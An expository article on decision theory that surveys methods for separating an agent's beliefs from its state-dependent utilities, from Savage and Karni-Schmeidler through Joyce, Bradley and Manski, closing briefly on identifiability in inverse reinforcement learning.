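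The probabilities are unique if in every state the agent prefers some outcome to another. This partly solves the problem of the version of Mr. Smith who would be indifferent to money if his wife died. If anything else on offer would still matter to him after her death, his preferences among outcome–state lotteries will show this, and his choices between acts will then reveal how likely he thinks her death is. If only money is on offer, the lotteries don't help. Karni and Schmeidler give an example of this kind in which the probability of the state can be any number that is at least 0 and less than 1.

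Later versions changed what the agent has to compare. Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind showed in 1983 that adding the agent's ranking of acts under one hypothetical probability distribution is enough to fix the beliefs. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane had the agent compare lotteries in different states. In their currency example, such a comparison would show whether dollars or yen have constant value for the agent. An agent who supposes that rates of 100 and 150 yen to the dollar are equally likely will be indifferent about the rate at which it wins a dollar if dollars have constant value, but will prefer to win the dollar at 150 if yen do.

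Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine anyone choosing between the stadium in the rain and television in the sunshine, but they reply that people make similar choices whenever their acts affect the state. For example, a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes the probability of surviving the journey. But this choice alone does not seem to show an observer how much the traveller values survival. The observer would also have to know how dangerous the traveller thinks the flight and the road are, and those are the kind of beliefs the observer set out to discover.

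Comparisons at a single stipulated probability are easier to observe. The football fan could commit to a plan for every possible forecast and carry out the part that applies on the day. The observer must still assume that the fan will believe the forecast.

### Agents who influence the state

In 1961, Jacques Drèze proposed studying agents who can affect which state occurs. Decision theorists call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a well-insured person may take less care to avoid a loss. The observer needs to see only ordinary choices between acts.

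Suppose a manager can set the chance of a good year for her company anywhere between 40% and 60% without losing any utility by doing so. A contract that gives her a utility of 10 in a good year and nothing in a bad one is worth 6 to her, because she will set the chance of a good year at 60%. The opposite contract is also worth 6, because she will set that chance at 40%. Someone with fixed probabilities could not value both contracts at more than 5.

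Trying to reweight her utilities shows why her influence helps fix her beliefs. Under the first contract, we can raise the probability of a good year from 60% to 75% if we divide her utilities in good years by 1.25. The probability of a bad year must then fall from 40% to 25%, which means multiplying it by 0.625. But if her utilities depend only on the state, the same factors must apply under the second contract. There they raise the probability of a good year from 40% to 50% and lower that of a bad year from 60% to 37.5%. These add up to 87.5% rather than 100%, so the new description fails.

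In general, an alternative description multiplies the probability of each state by a positive number *k*(*s*) and divides the utilities in that state by the same number. The new probabilities must add up to 1 for every act *f*:

*p*<sub>*f*</sub>(*s*₁)·*k*(*s*₁) + *p*<sub>*f*</sub>(*s*₂)·*k*(*s*₂) + … = 1

Setting every *k*(*s*) to 1 always satisfies these equations. Savage's agent has the same probabilities for every act, so there is only one equation, and it has many other solutions. Building on Drèze, Baccelli proves that setting every *k*(*s*) to 1 is the only solution if the agent's acts involve as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states. Lists are linearly independent if none is a sum of multiples of the others.

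Baccelli gives two cases with three states. The totals below show what happens if we multiply the probabilities of the three states by 2, 1 and 2/3.

| Act | Probabilities, dependent case | New total | Probabilities, independent case | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1 | 5/8, 1/8, 1/4 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 1/12, 2/3, 1/4 | 1 | 3/10, 1/10, 3/5 | 1.10 |

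In the dependent case, the probabilities for act 2 are halfway between those for acts 1 and 3, so act 2 adds no new equation. We can then describe the agent as considering all three states equally likely under act 1 if we halve the agent's utilities in the first state and multiply them by 1.5 in the third, but no such description exists in the independent case.

Drèze concluded that a subjective probability "can be defined precisely only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker". Baccelli shows that this is too strong, because some agents who have no influence still have probabilities that vary with the act. An investor who is unsure whether the chance of a good year is 40% or 60% might judge every contract by the less favourable figure, a rule called maxmin expected utility. The investor values each of the manager's two contracts at 4 instead of 6, but the equations are the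 same as the manager's and rule out every alternative. The investor's choices therefore determine the whole range of probabilities. The same argument covers many other theories that depart from expected utility.

Baccelli still calls this a partial solution. It assumes that utilities don't change with the act in a way that also depends on the state. Without that assumption, an observer could reweight each act separately, and the original problem would return. Baccelli considers the assumption weaker than Savage's but comparable to it, since observing choices can't show whether it holds either. The proof also assumes that exerting influence has no disutility for the agent, or the same disutility however the agent does it.

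The result also does not help identify the beliefs of an agent who maximises expected utility with fixed probabilities, which many theorists regard as the rational way to choose. For an agent who follows the maxmin rule, even a unique range of probabilities may not be enough to identify the beliefs. An investor's range of 40% to 60% might reflect what the investor believes, but it might also reflect a dislike of uncertainty, and the observer would still have to separate the two.

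### Choices under different information

The economist Jay Lu considers agents who make similar decisions many times, with different information each time. *Random Choice and Private Information* (Lu 2016) shows that an observer who can't see an agent's information can recover it from how often the agent chooses each option. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu 2019) extends the approach to state-dependent utility.

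The frequency of different forecasts helps the observer, but a single forecast doesn't, because the rival descriptions still agree after the agent updates on it. Suppose a weather service forecasts rain before 60% of rainy days and 20% of dry days, and the agent carries an umbrella only when the forecast is rain. The observer doesn't hear the forecasts but sees the agent carry an umbrella on 40% of days. The agent's bets fit a prior probability of rain of either 50% or 80%, with different utilities for each.

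| | Prior of 50% | Prior of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain after a forecast of rain | 75% | 92.3% |
| Probability of rain after a forecast of dry weather | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Average of these, with rain forecast on 40% of days | 50% | 76.9% |
| How often the agent expects a forecast of rain | 40% | 52% |

If an agent updates by conditionalization, the average of its updated probabilities, weighted by how often it expects each forecast, must equal its prior. With rain forecast on 40% of days, the second description has an average of 76.9%, which is below the prior it assigns. The average will always be too low if the observer overstates the agent's prior, and too high if the observer understates it. The observer can't run this test on one decision after one forecast, because they can't learn from that decision how often each forecast occurs.

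In this example, the observer compares the agent's choices with and without forecasts. UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), an abstract of a talk by Lu, states the general result that preferences before a signal and choice frequencies after it together determine the prior, the utilities and the reliability of the signals. Lu's 2019 result uses choice frequencies under two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other. If the observer already knows how the signals relate to the states, one source is enough.

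UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes how the method could help to explain discrimination in hiring. Suppose two managers each hire 20% of the minority applicants they interview. One correctly believes that only 20% of their applicants are qualified. The other knows that half of theirs are qualified, but dislikes the group and hires only those who seem outstanding. If both managers started using a perfect test of ability, the first would still hire 20%. The second would hire up to 50%, unless their dislike outweighed the benefit of hiring a qualified person. Automated credit scores could provide a similar comparison for bank loans, and better diagnostic equipment could do so for doctors whom drug companies may be paying to recommend their products.

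Lu assumes that the agent updates correctly and that information changes its beliefs but not its tastes. A manager who comes to like members of the group after seeing their test results would violate the second assumption. The signals must also arrive about as often as the agent expects. Suppose an agent thinks rain is 80% likely in a place where it rains on half of all days. The agent will still hear a forecast of rain on 40% of days, and an observer who knows how reliable the forecasts are will wrongly conclude that the agent thinks rain is 50% likely.

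### A variable in which the agent has no stake

Choice frequencies are unavailable for events that happen only once, such as a particular election or one person's illness. For these cases, *Belief Identification by Proxy* (Tsakas 2026) adds another variable, called a proxy, that the agent has no stake in once the state is known.

In Tsakas's example, a woman's husband is paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, and the observer wants to know how likely she thinks he is to recover within a year. Suppose she thinks the chance is 10%, and money would be worth twice as much to her if he recovered. The observer would then infer from her bets a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%.

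Her husband enters a clinical trial that gives each patient either a new drug or a placebo. She knows that each has a 50% chance, but not which he receives. The observer offers her two sets of bets on whether he got the drug. One set counts only if he recovers, and the other only if he doesn't. Within each set, she receives any winnings in the same state of his health, so the value of money in that state affects both sides of a bet equally. Her choices show that she thinks he is 80% likely to have had the drug if he recovers and 40% likely if he doesn't.

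If *r* is her overall probability that he will recover, these figures must agree with the 50% chance of getting the drug:

0.8·*r* + 0.4·(1 − *r*) = 0.5

The only solution is *r* = 0.25, which gives the following probabilities:

| | Recovers | Remains paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The 25% includes the drug's possible benefit. Since the placebo should make no difference, her probability of recovery without the trial is her probability given the placebo, 0.05/0.50 = 10%. An observer can no longer double the odds of recovery by reweighting, because that would raise *r* to 40% and the chance that he received the drug to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 56%, when she knows it is 50%.

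Tsakas lists four conditions for a suitable proxy:

- Once she knows her husband's state of health, she doesn't care whether he had the drug. Unpleasant side effects would violate this condition.
- Some event involving the proxy, here receiving the placebo, leaves her original belief unchanged. It would not if taking part in the trial itself improved his health.
- She accepts the announced 50% chance.
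- Her probabilities for the proxy given the different states are linearly independent. With two states, this means only that she thinks the drug and his recovery are connected.

The observer can use her bets to test the last condition if the first one holds, but ordinary choices can't test the other three. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, which affects the outcome only through the cause whose effect is being estimated. A researcher can't prove that a variable affects the outcome in no other way, but can choose one for which that is believable. An observer with doubts about the drug trial could likewise use a gene that half of all men have and that affects nothing but recovery, or a favourable prognosis from someone who is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan.

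This freedom to choose is the best argument for the method. It is easier to believe that the woman doesn't care which pill her husband took, once she knows whether he has recovered, than that money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers. The proxy can also concern a past event, which the agent can no longer influence.

But the result can be very sensitive to the announced probability. Suppose she gives the same answers of 80% and 40% but privately thinks the chance that he received the drug is 45%. Her probability of recovery without the drug is then about 4.5%, whereas it would be 25% if she thought the chance he received the drug was 60%. In both cases, an observer who assumes she accepts the announced 50% will report 10%. These errors become larger as her two answers get closer.

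She must also combine probabilities correctly, which people often fail to do. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), an earlier version of the work, suggests correcting for such errors with separate data on how people update their beliefs.

### A test for the direction of error

Before developing the proxy method, Tsakas proposed a simpler test that shows only whether someone's bets overstate or understate their belief. In the example from *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas 2021), a Democrat states how likely a Democratic candidate is to win, and more accurate answers give her a better chance of a prize. The experimenter then offers her a choice between two coin tosses. In one, either she gets the prize and the experimenter donates to the candidate's campaign, or neither happens. In the other, either she gets the prize or the campaign gets the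 donation, but not both.

Suppose she thinks the candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and the prize is worth 10 to her if he wins and 5 if he loses. Her answer to the first question will be about 67%, because she prefers to win the prize when it is worth more. A donation that raises his chance to 52% raises the average value of the prize from 7.5 to 7.6, so she will choose the coin toss that pairs the donation with the prize. From that choice, the experimenter can infer that 67% is too high. Her wish for the candidate to win doesn't affect the choice, because both coin tosses give the campaign the same chance of a donation.

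The experimenter needs to know that the donation would help the candidate, but not by how much. Earlier methods for measuring the belief itself were much harder to carry out. Two of them, one by Karni and one by Karni and Jean-Yves Jaffray, approach the right answer only as the prizes become arbitrarily large, so an experimenter must either offer very large prizes or use hypothetical money. In 2021, Tsakas wrote that empirical researchers had not adopted these methods. Tsakas supports the proxy method with proofs and worked examples but no experiment, so it remains unclear how well people would answer its questions.

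### What the observer must already know

Each method replaces the assumption that utilities are the same in every state with an assumption that is easier to defend in some situations.

| Method | What the observer uses | What the choices can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome–state lotteries | Choices under stipulated probabilities | The agent accepts those probabilities and keeps its actual tastes |
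| Influence on the state | Ordinary choices by an agent whose probabilities vary with the act | Utilities don't vary with the act, for example because of effort |
| Different information | Choice frequencies in many similar cases | Information leaves tastes alone, and signals arrive as often as the agent expects |
| Proxy | Bets on a related variable, each conditional on a state | The agent has no further stake in the variable and accepts its announced probability |

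All four methods assume that tastes stay the same while probabilities change. If utilities could change with each lottery, act, signal or proxy, the observer could adjust them to cancel any difference in probability. Ordinary experience often supports the assumption. For example, a weather forecast probably doesn't change how much someone dislikes getting wet. But an effort to prevent a bad year may well make a manager's work less pleasant, which would violate the assumption.

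Three of the methods also require the observer to know one of the agent's beliefs in advance. The football fan must accept the forecast, the umbrella carrier must expect forecasts of rain as often as they occur, and the woman must believe that her husband had a 50% chance of receiving the drug. These beliefs are easier to establish than the ones the observer wants to discover, because they concern announced chances or observed frequencies. But the woman's bets can't show whether she accepts the 50% figure, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her.

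## Can beliefs be settled without looking at preferences?

An observer who has to ask the agent about one belief could ask about all of them. The statistician Morris DeGroot took this approach in his 1970 textbook *Optimal Statistical Decisions*. Savage had defined "at least as likely as" by which event an agent would prefer to stake a prize on. DeGroot left the phrase undefined, as geometry leaves "point" undefined, and stated axioms for it directly.

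To get numerical probabilities, he assumed that the agent can also compare any event with something like an ideal spinner, whose pointer is equally likely to stop anywhere on the dial. If the agent finds rain exactly as likely as the pointer stopping in the first 80% of the dial, its probability for rain is 80%. The comparison involves no prizes, so it doesn't matter what a prize would be worth in the rain.

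Once the observer knows the probabilities, they can divide them out of the agent's choices to find the utilities. The method works even for the version of Mr. Smith who would be indifferent to money if his wife died. His bets make her death look impossible, but he can still say it is as likely as a coin landing heads.

### Preference, belief and coherence

Jeffrey's theory has axioms only for preference. Joyce adds a confidence ranking, which orders propositions by how sure the agent is of them, and divides the theory into three conditions:

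- The preference ranking must have at least one representation.
- At least one probability function must fit the confidence ranking.
- The two rankings must cohere, so that the agent holds every comparative belief that its preferences commit it to.

Joyce defines a manifest confidence ranking to state the third condition exactly. This ranking places *X* at least as high as *Y* if every representation of the agent's preferences gives *X* at least as high a probability as *Y*. If the representations disagree, it does not compare the two. Coherence requires the agent's own confidence ranking to include every manifest comparison, and the agent may add others.

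Every representation of the agent waiting for news gives neutral news a probability of 40%, but the representations split the other 60% between good and bad news in every possible proportion. The manifest ranking therefore places "good or bad" above "neutral", but it doesn't rank good, bad and neutral news against one another. Its only other comparisons involving these three pieces of news follow from logic alone, such as "good or neutral" being at least as likely as "good".

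Suppose that the agent is more confident that the news will be good than that it will be neutral, and also more confident that the news won't be good than that it won't be neutral. No probability function fits both opinions, because raising the probability of a proposition lowers the probability of its negation. But the agent's preferences don't settle either comparison, so it can hold both opinions and still satisfy the conditions on preference and coherence. Joyce proves that this can happen whenever preferences are bounded, which he expects to be the normal case for rational agents.

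Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage had hoped to derive the laws of probability from the rationality of preferences. Joyce's result blocks that derivation in Jeffrey's theory, and he concludes that obeying those laws is a separate requirement on belief. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, worries about such derivations more generally. They are meant to support a norm for beliefs but depend on preferences, and it isn't clear that preferences have anything to do with knowledge and evidence.

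### The Buddhist without desires

One could save the derivation by saying that a rational agent has no comparative beliefs beyond the manifest ones. The agent waiting for news would then have no opinion about whether good news is more likely than neutral news, so it could not have an incoherent one.

Joyce objects that this makes the ability to hold beliefs depend on the strength of one's desires. Suppose the neutral news leaves open a tiny chance of something ten times as good as the good news, and an equal chance of something ten times as bad as the bad news. Desirabilities now run from −10 to 10, so the number *c* in Bolker's equations must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The probability of good news must then be between 27% and 33%, below the 40% for neutral news. So the agent would gain the ability to believe that neutral news is more likely than good news just because it came to care intensely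 about two remote possibilities.

Joyce's most striking example is a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire. This person can still take one thing as evidence for another and think some events unlikely. But every probability function fits someone who is indifferent between all propositions, so the manifest ranking would contain only what logic requires. The Buddhist could not even think an asteroid strike less likely than rain. (Joyce notes that Jeffrey credited the philosopher Isaac Levi with this point.)

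The argument seems decisive against the claim that an agent's beliefs consist entirely in its actual preferences. A defender could still say that the Buddhist's beliefs consist in how he would bet if he wanted something. But his current choices don't reveal how he would bet, so the defender would have to give up the idea that actual preferences provide all the evidence about beliefs.

### Axioms for a confidence ranking

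De Finetti proposed axioms for comparing probabilities. They require that the agent can compare any two propositions and that these comparisons are transitive. No proposition can be less likely than a contradiction, and a tautology must be more likely than a contradiction. If *Z* is incompatible with both *X* and *Y*, then *X* is at least as likely as *Y* exactly when "*X* or *Z*" is at least as likely as "*Y* or *Z*".

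The last axiom rules out the agent's incoherent opinions about the news. If good news is more likely than neutral news, then "good or bad" must be more likely than "neutral or bad", but the agent believed it was less likely.

These axioms are not enough to fix the probabilities. Elliott, in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, gives three probability functions for the same three states, which we can call rain, cloud and sunshine:

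| | Rain | Cloud | Sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Second function | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Third function | 50% | 40% | 10% |

All three rank every event the same way. For example, rain is as likely as "cloud or sunshine", and cloud is more likely than sunshine. If someone reported only these comparisons, their report would not determine what probability they assign to sunshine.

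In 1964, the mathematician Cesáreo Villegas found two conditions that, together with de Finetti's axioms, guarantee that exactly one probability function fits the ranking. The first is continuity, which requires that if "*X*₁ or *X*₂ or … or *X*ₙ" is never more likely than *Y*, however many propositions we include, then the infinite disjunction isn't more likely than *Y* either. The second is that every proposition more likely than a contradiction has a part that is less likely than the whole but still more likely than a contradiction.

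They do this by providing something like DeGroot's spinner within the ranking. The agent can divide the tautology into equally likely parts as small as we like. These parts serve the same purpose as the sequences of coin tosses in Savage's theory.

*A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms* (Mackenzie 2019) shows that comparisons of likelihood can determine a unique probability function even when some events are indivisible. Given continuity, either of two conditions is enough. The first is that some event with no indivisible parts is at least as likely as its complement. The second is that, for each indivisible event, there are enough non-overlapping, less likely events to form three groups, each at least as likely as the indivisible event.

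### Joining the two rankings

Joyce combines Bolker's axioms for preference with the axioms of de Finetti and Villegas for belief, and he needs two further conditions to link the preference and belief rankings. Under the first, the agent must regard *X* as no more likely than a contradiction if and only if adding *X* to an incompatible proposition that is better or worse than *X* leaves that proposition's desirability unchanged.

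The second condition covers the cases in which preferences do settle a comparison of probabilities. For example, if the researcher thinks acceptance is better than revisions but prefers "revisions or rejection" to "acceptance or rejection", her confidence ranking must place revisions at least as high as acceptance.

Joyce proves that an agent who meets all these conditions has a unique probability function, which fits the confidence ranking and combines with a desirability function to represent the preferences. The desirability function is also unique once a zero and unit are chosen.

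Part of the proof shows how little the observer needs to take from the confidence ranking. Start with any representation of the preferences, such as the one that gives good news a probability of 30% and a desirability of 1. If the confidence ranking gives good news a probability of 45%, then

*c* = (0.45 − 0.30) / (0.30 × 1) = 0.5

and Bolker's equations determine everything else, including how much the agent minds bad news.

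The observer can also use this to check the agent's answers. If the agent reported probabilities of 45% for good news, 35% for neutral news and 20% for bad news, its answers would satisfy every law of probability. But they wouldn't fit its preferences, because the probability of neutral news is 40% for every value of *c*.

*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* extends the method to beliefs and preferences under a supposition, such as that one performs a certain act. The theorem again assumes both a belief ranking and a preference ranking, and it gives unique probabilities. Because it allows different kinds of supposition, both causal decision theorists and followers of Jeffrey can use it.

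Elliott also starts from both rankings, but uses preferences to supply what the confidence ranking leaves out. In the weather example, the first probability function makes rain three times as likely as sunshine, so a gain of 1 if it rains is worth as much as a gain of 3 if it is sunny. Under the second function it is worth as much as a gain of 4 if it is sunny, and under the third, a gain of 5. An observer can tell the functions apart by seeing which trade the agent considers fair.

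However, Elliott's theorem gives each outcome the same utility in every state. Without that restriction, the trade of 1 for 3 also fits the second function if we multiply utilities by 8/9 in cloudy weather and by 4/3 in sunshine. The confidence ranking can't exclude this description, because the two functions order all events identically. A confidence ranking removes the freedom in Savage's theory only if it is rich enough to fix the probabilities by itself.

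### Preferences about conditionals

In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006), Richard Bradley obtains unique probabilities without a separate confidence ranking. Agents in his theory rank conditional prospects, such as "if it rains, the trip is cancelled", along with ordinary propositions. An agent prefers one conditional to another if it would rather the first were true.

If the tautology has a desirability of 0, the value of a conditional is

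*V*(if *X*, then *Y*) = *P*(*X*) · [*V*(*X* and *Y*) − *V*(*X*)]

Suppose someone values rain with a lift home 5 more than rain as such, and values "if it rains, I get a lift home" at 1. The probability of rain must then be 1/5. The value of a lift can depend on the weather, since the formula uses only its value in the rain.

Preferences about conditionals also distinguish the two descriptions of the agent waiting for news. Suppose the agent doesn't care how a coin lands. The prospect that the news is good if the coin lands heads and bad if it lands tails is then as good as neutral news in the first description and worse than neutral news in the second. The coin toss in the previous section gave the same result, but here the agent only has to say what it would prefer to be true.

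To find suitable coins, Bradley adapts Ramsey's method of using neutral propositions. The agent ranks both "good news" and "heads and good news", so its preferences can show whether it cares about heads, which choices between bets could not show.

The theorem requires strong assumptions about the agent. The agent must rank every conditional prospect, and for any prospects we pick there must be fair coins that are neutral with respect to them. Bradley also needs a "mitigation condition", which he admits is not weak. For any two propositions, some addition must make the first exactly as desirable as the second. He considers this a technical aid that simplifies the proof without shaping its result. Joyce had objected to the same assumption in an earlier version of Bradley's theorem, and it seems as hard to accept as Fishburn's act that makes up for an asteroid strike.

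Bradley also assumes that for any two prospects there is one whose value is their sum, and that for any prospect there is another exactly as bad as the first is good. Repeatedly adding a prospect's value to itself then gives prospects whose values have no upper or lower limit. But Bolker's theorem already fixes the probabilities of an agent whose desires are unbounded in both directions. Bradley says that he could restrict the assumption to prospects within certain bounds, though this would make the mathematics more complicated. The case for his approach depends on that restricted version, because agents with bounded desires are the ones whose probabilities still need to be fixed.

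Bradley also has to give conditionals their own logic. He assumes that the probability of a conditional equals the conditional probability of its second part given its first, and David Lewis and others showed that this leads to contradictions if conditionals obey the same logic as ordinary propositions. Bradley's later *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015) builds on the theorems of Bolker and Joyce and states rationality conditions for both comparative belief and comparative desire.

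### What is the evidence for a confidence ranking?

Economists have a good reason to prefer choices to statements as evidence of belief. Baccelli explains that inferring beliefs from preferences is partly a way to ensure that the agent is ready to act on them. A confidence ranking alone doesn't ensure this. Mr. Smith might tell his wife that her chances are good to comfort her. He might also mean it and still act as if her chances were poor.

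Paying people for accurate answers gives them a reason to be careful, but it also turns their answers into bets. This is why the Democrat in Tsakas's example would overstate her candidate's chances. The observer can therefore either ask without paying and hope for honest answers, or pay and correct for how much the payment is worth to the person answering.

Robert Nau, a decision theorist at Duke University, accepts that choices alone can't settle what a person believes. He writes in *Research Summary* that probabilities and utilities will generally be mixed together unless an observer can credibly obtain purely intuitive judgments of belief, which in practice means relying on what people say. De Finetti, whose axioms Joyce uses, also defined probabilities by the odds at which a person would bet money, but Nau notes in *De Finetti was Right* (2001) that those odds need not depend on beliefs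 alone.

Nau responds by not separating beliefs from desires. Suppose an agent thinks rain is 50% likely and values money twice as much in the rain. An observer would infer from its bets that it assigns rain a probability of 2/3. By carrying an umbrella, the agent gains 6 units of utility if it rains and loses 2 if it is dry. If a dollar is worth 2 units in the rain and 1 when it is dry, the agent will say that the umbrella is worth $3 in the rain and costs $2 otherwise. An adviser who knows only the bets and the dollar amounts calculates 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 2 = $1.33 and recommends the umbrella. The agent calculates 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 units and reaches the same conclusion. The adviser overstates the chance of rain and understates the umbrella's value in the rain relative to its cost in dry weather, and these errors cancel.

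Nau concludes that being unable to separate beliefs from desires is no problem in principle for statistical decision theory or economics. That seems right for an adviser helping the agent pursue its own ends. But Mrs. Smith wants her husband's opinion for a decision of her own, so she still needs to separate his beliefs from his desires.

Joyce replies to those who insist on choices that their theories require implausibly rich sets of prospects. To compare any two events *X* and *Y*, they need a prospect for each event, with the outcome if *X* occurs exactly as desirable as the outcome if *Y* occurs, and the outcome if *X* doesn't occur exactly as desirable as the outcome if *Y* doesn't. Such prospects are easy to find for rain and a coin toss, where simple bets will do, but may not exist for two events at opposite ends of the preference ranking.

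Joyce's theorem also requires the agent to compare every proposition with every other and to divide each one without end. He treats these as requirements of coherent extendibility, so a rational agent may have gaps in its opinions as long as it could fill them without breaking the axioms. This is more reasonable than demanding impossible acts, because people can form new opinions. However, an agent with gaps can usually fill them in several ways, each with its own probability function, so it isn't clear that Joyce can guarantee unique probabilities for realistic agents.

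Those who defend choices as evidence of belief cannot consistently reject all verbal evidence. Baccelli argues that any complete method for identifying the beliefs of agents who can't influence events must go beyond choices. In Karni and Schmeidler's method, for example, Mr. Smith might have to compare "$100 and the operation has succeeded" with "$0 and the operation has failed". Nobody could give him that choice, so the observer must ask him which he prefers. It is simpler to ask him how likely his wife is to survive, a question surgeons are used to answering.

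Treating belief as a second starting point solves the mathematical problem, but the observer must still find out which confidence ranking the agent has. The axioms can't determine this, because we can take any permitted value of *c*, calculate the probabilities and rank the propositions by them. The resulting confidence ranking will satisfy de Finetti's and Villegas's axioms and both of Joyce's linking conditions, and Joyce's theorem will return the same probabilities.

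In Jeffrey's theory the observer lacks only one number, and a single well-chosen question about good news can supply it. The agent's answers to further questions must then agree with its preferences, so the observer can catch many careless or dishonest reports. But the observer can't catch an agent whose answers are consistently too hopeful in the way that Bolker's equations allow. Such an agent could report 45% for good news and 15% for bad news when it believed 30% for each, and its preferences would agree with both sets of figures. If its report is mistaken, something other than its preferences and answers must make it mistaken.

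## What happens when an observer infers beliefs and goals together from behaviour?

The arguments so far mostly assume that the observer knows the agent's whole preference ranking. In practice, observers see a limited number of choices, some of which may be mistakes.

Suppose a traveller takes a detour, which they count as a loss of 8, instead of crossing a bridge. They might think the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and count the fall as a loss of 1,000, or think it has a 10% chance and count the fall as a loss of 100. The expected loss from crossing is 10 in both cases, so an observer couldn't find out which is true by making the detour longer.

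Other observations, in which either the probability or the loss is known, would separate the two explanations. Suppose a notice on a second bridge gives its chance of collapse as 2%. If the traveller believes the notice and the fall would be just as bad, the expected loss is 20 on the first explanation and 2 on the second, so only a traveller with the larger loss would still take an 8-unit detour. The observer could also watch the traveller send a parcel worth 500 on an unmanned cart that can take either of the original routes. If the traveller puts the chance of collapse at 1%, the parcel's expected loss on the bridge is 5 and the traveller sends it that way. At 10%, the expected loss is 50 and the traveller sends it by the detour.

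Much of the ambiguity about the traveller therefore comes from a shortage of data. But some would remain no matter how many parcels the traveller sent, because we can infer the probability from the parcel only if losing it would matter as much after a collapse as at any other time. Choices between acts can't settle whether it would, which is Savage's problem again. The traveller might also be irrational, perhaps avoiding all bridges out of habit, in which case neither explanation is right.

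### Expectations in economic data

Specially designed choices can serve the same purpose as the notice or the parcel, but economists often have only records of what people happened to do. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that economists can't infer preferences from such records unless they also know what people expected.

One of his examples is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and the responder either accepts or leaves both players with nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski considers proposers with two possible aims and three possible beliefs about how the chance of acceptance depends on the offer. If they have $12 to divide, their best offers are as follows:

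| Proposer's aim | Chance rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | Chance rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for half | Chance rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much money as possible for the proposer | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| The largest product of the two players' payoffs, a strong form of fairness | $6 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types of proposer offer half, including two that care only about their own money. Proposers with the middle belief offer half whatever their aim, so even an observer who knew that a proposer held this belief would need to see another choice to infer the aim.

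Economists usually get an answer by assuming rational expectations, which means that people know the true probabilities, so only their preferences remain to be inferred. Manski considers this "hopelessly optimistic", since people face the same problems of inference as economists do. A student deciding whether to go to college has to estimate how much a degree would raise their earnings, which labour economists still argue about. A 1971 study assumed that students ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, while a 1979 study assumed that they take it into account correctly. If students ignore it, a researcher who assumes otherwise may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

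Manski proposes asking people for their probabilities in surveys and combining the answers with their choices. Since the early 1990s, economists have asked about topics such as job loss, crime, death and investment returns. *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* describes how economists have gradually become less reluctant to collect such data. This approach still assumes that people report their beliefs honestly, but that is a weaker assumption than that their beliefs are true. Manski suggests letting people give a range if they have no exact probability in mind.

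### Choices that affect the future

Assuming correct expectations is not always enough. Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to study decisions such as whether to study, work or retire, where each choice affects later options. In these models, the value of an option is

utility now + *β* · (expected value of the best choice next year) + a random shock

where the discount factor *β* measures how much the person cares about the future. The shock stands for influences the economist can't see, and it explains why people in the same circumstances choose differently.

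John Rust showed in 1994 that choice data generally don't determine such a model. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, assume that people know how their circumstances will change and that the economist knows how often people in each situation choose each option. They show that the economist must still fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future value of one reference option. Once these are fixed, exactly one set of current utilities for the other options fits the data, but fixing them differently gives another set that fits equally well.

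Suppose that 73% of young people study and 27% take a job, and that studying makes the following year worth 10 units more. Under a common assumption about the shocks, the percentages imply that studying is worth 1 unit more than a job overall. The difference in current utility between studying and a job must then be 1 − 10*β*, where *β* is the weight young people give to the following year. If *β* is 0, they enjoy studying 1 unit more than working. If *β* is 0.9, they enjoy it 8 units less and study for the sake of the future. Observing more young people would not determine *β*, because the percentages are already exact.

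Without the assumption that people's expectations are correct, the discount factor *β* is even harder to infer from their choices, because it multiplies what they expect. A young person with a *β* of 0.45 who expects studying to make the next year worth 20 units more would make the same choice as one with a *β* of 0.9 who expects a gain of 10.

Economists sometimes look for something that changes people's future prospects without changing their current utility, such as a reform that will raise graduates' pay in later years. If more people study as a result, they must care about the future, but Abbring (2020) shows that, contrary to common intuition, such evidence doesn't always identify a single discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar note that it is also hard to justify assuming correct expectations by appealing to experience, because people can't learn directly about the results of options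 they never choose. They may be able to learn from others who chose differently, if the unseen influences on those people's choices don't persist over time.

### Planners and rewards

Computer scientists study a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer an agent's reward function from its actions. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. A policy states what the agent does in each situation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2024)* notes that when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in a 2000 paper, they already acknowledged that many reward functions can fit one policy.

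Researchers often assume that the agent knows how its environment works, so that they don't have to infer its beliefs. For example, *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind (2024)* begins with a formula for inferring goals and beliefs jointly. It then assumes that the agent's beliefs match the true state of the environment, so they no longer have to be inferred separately.

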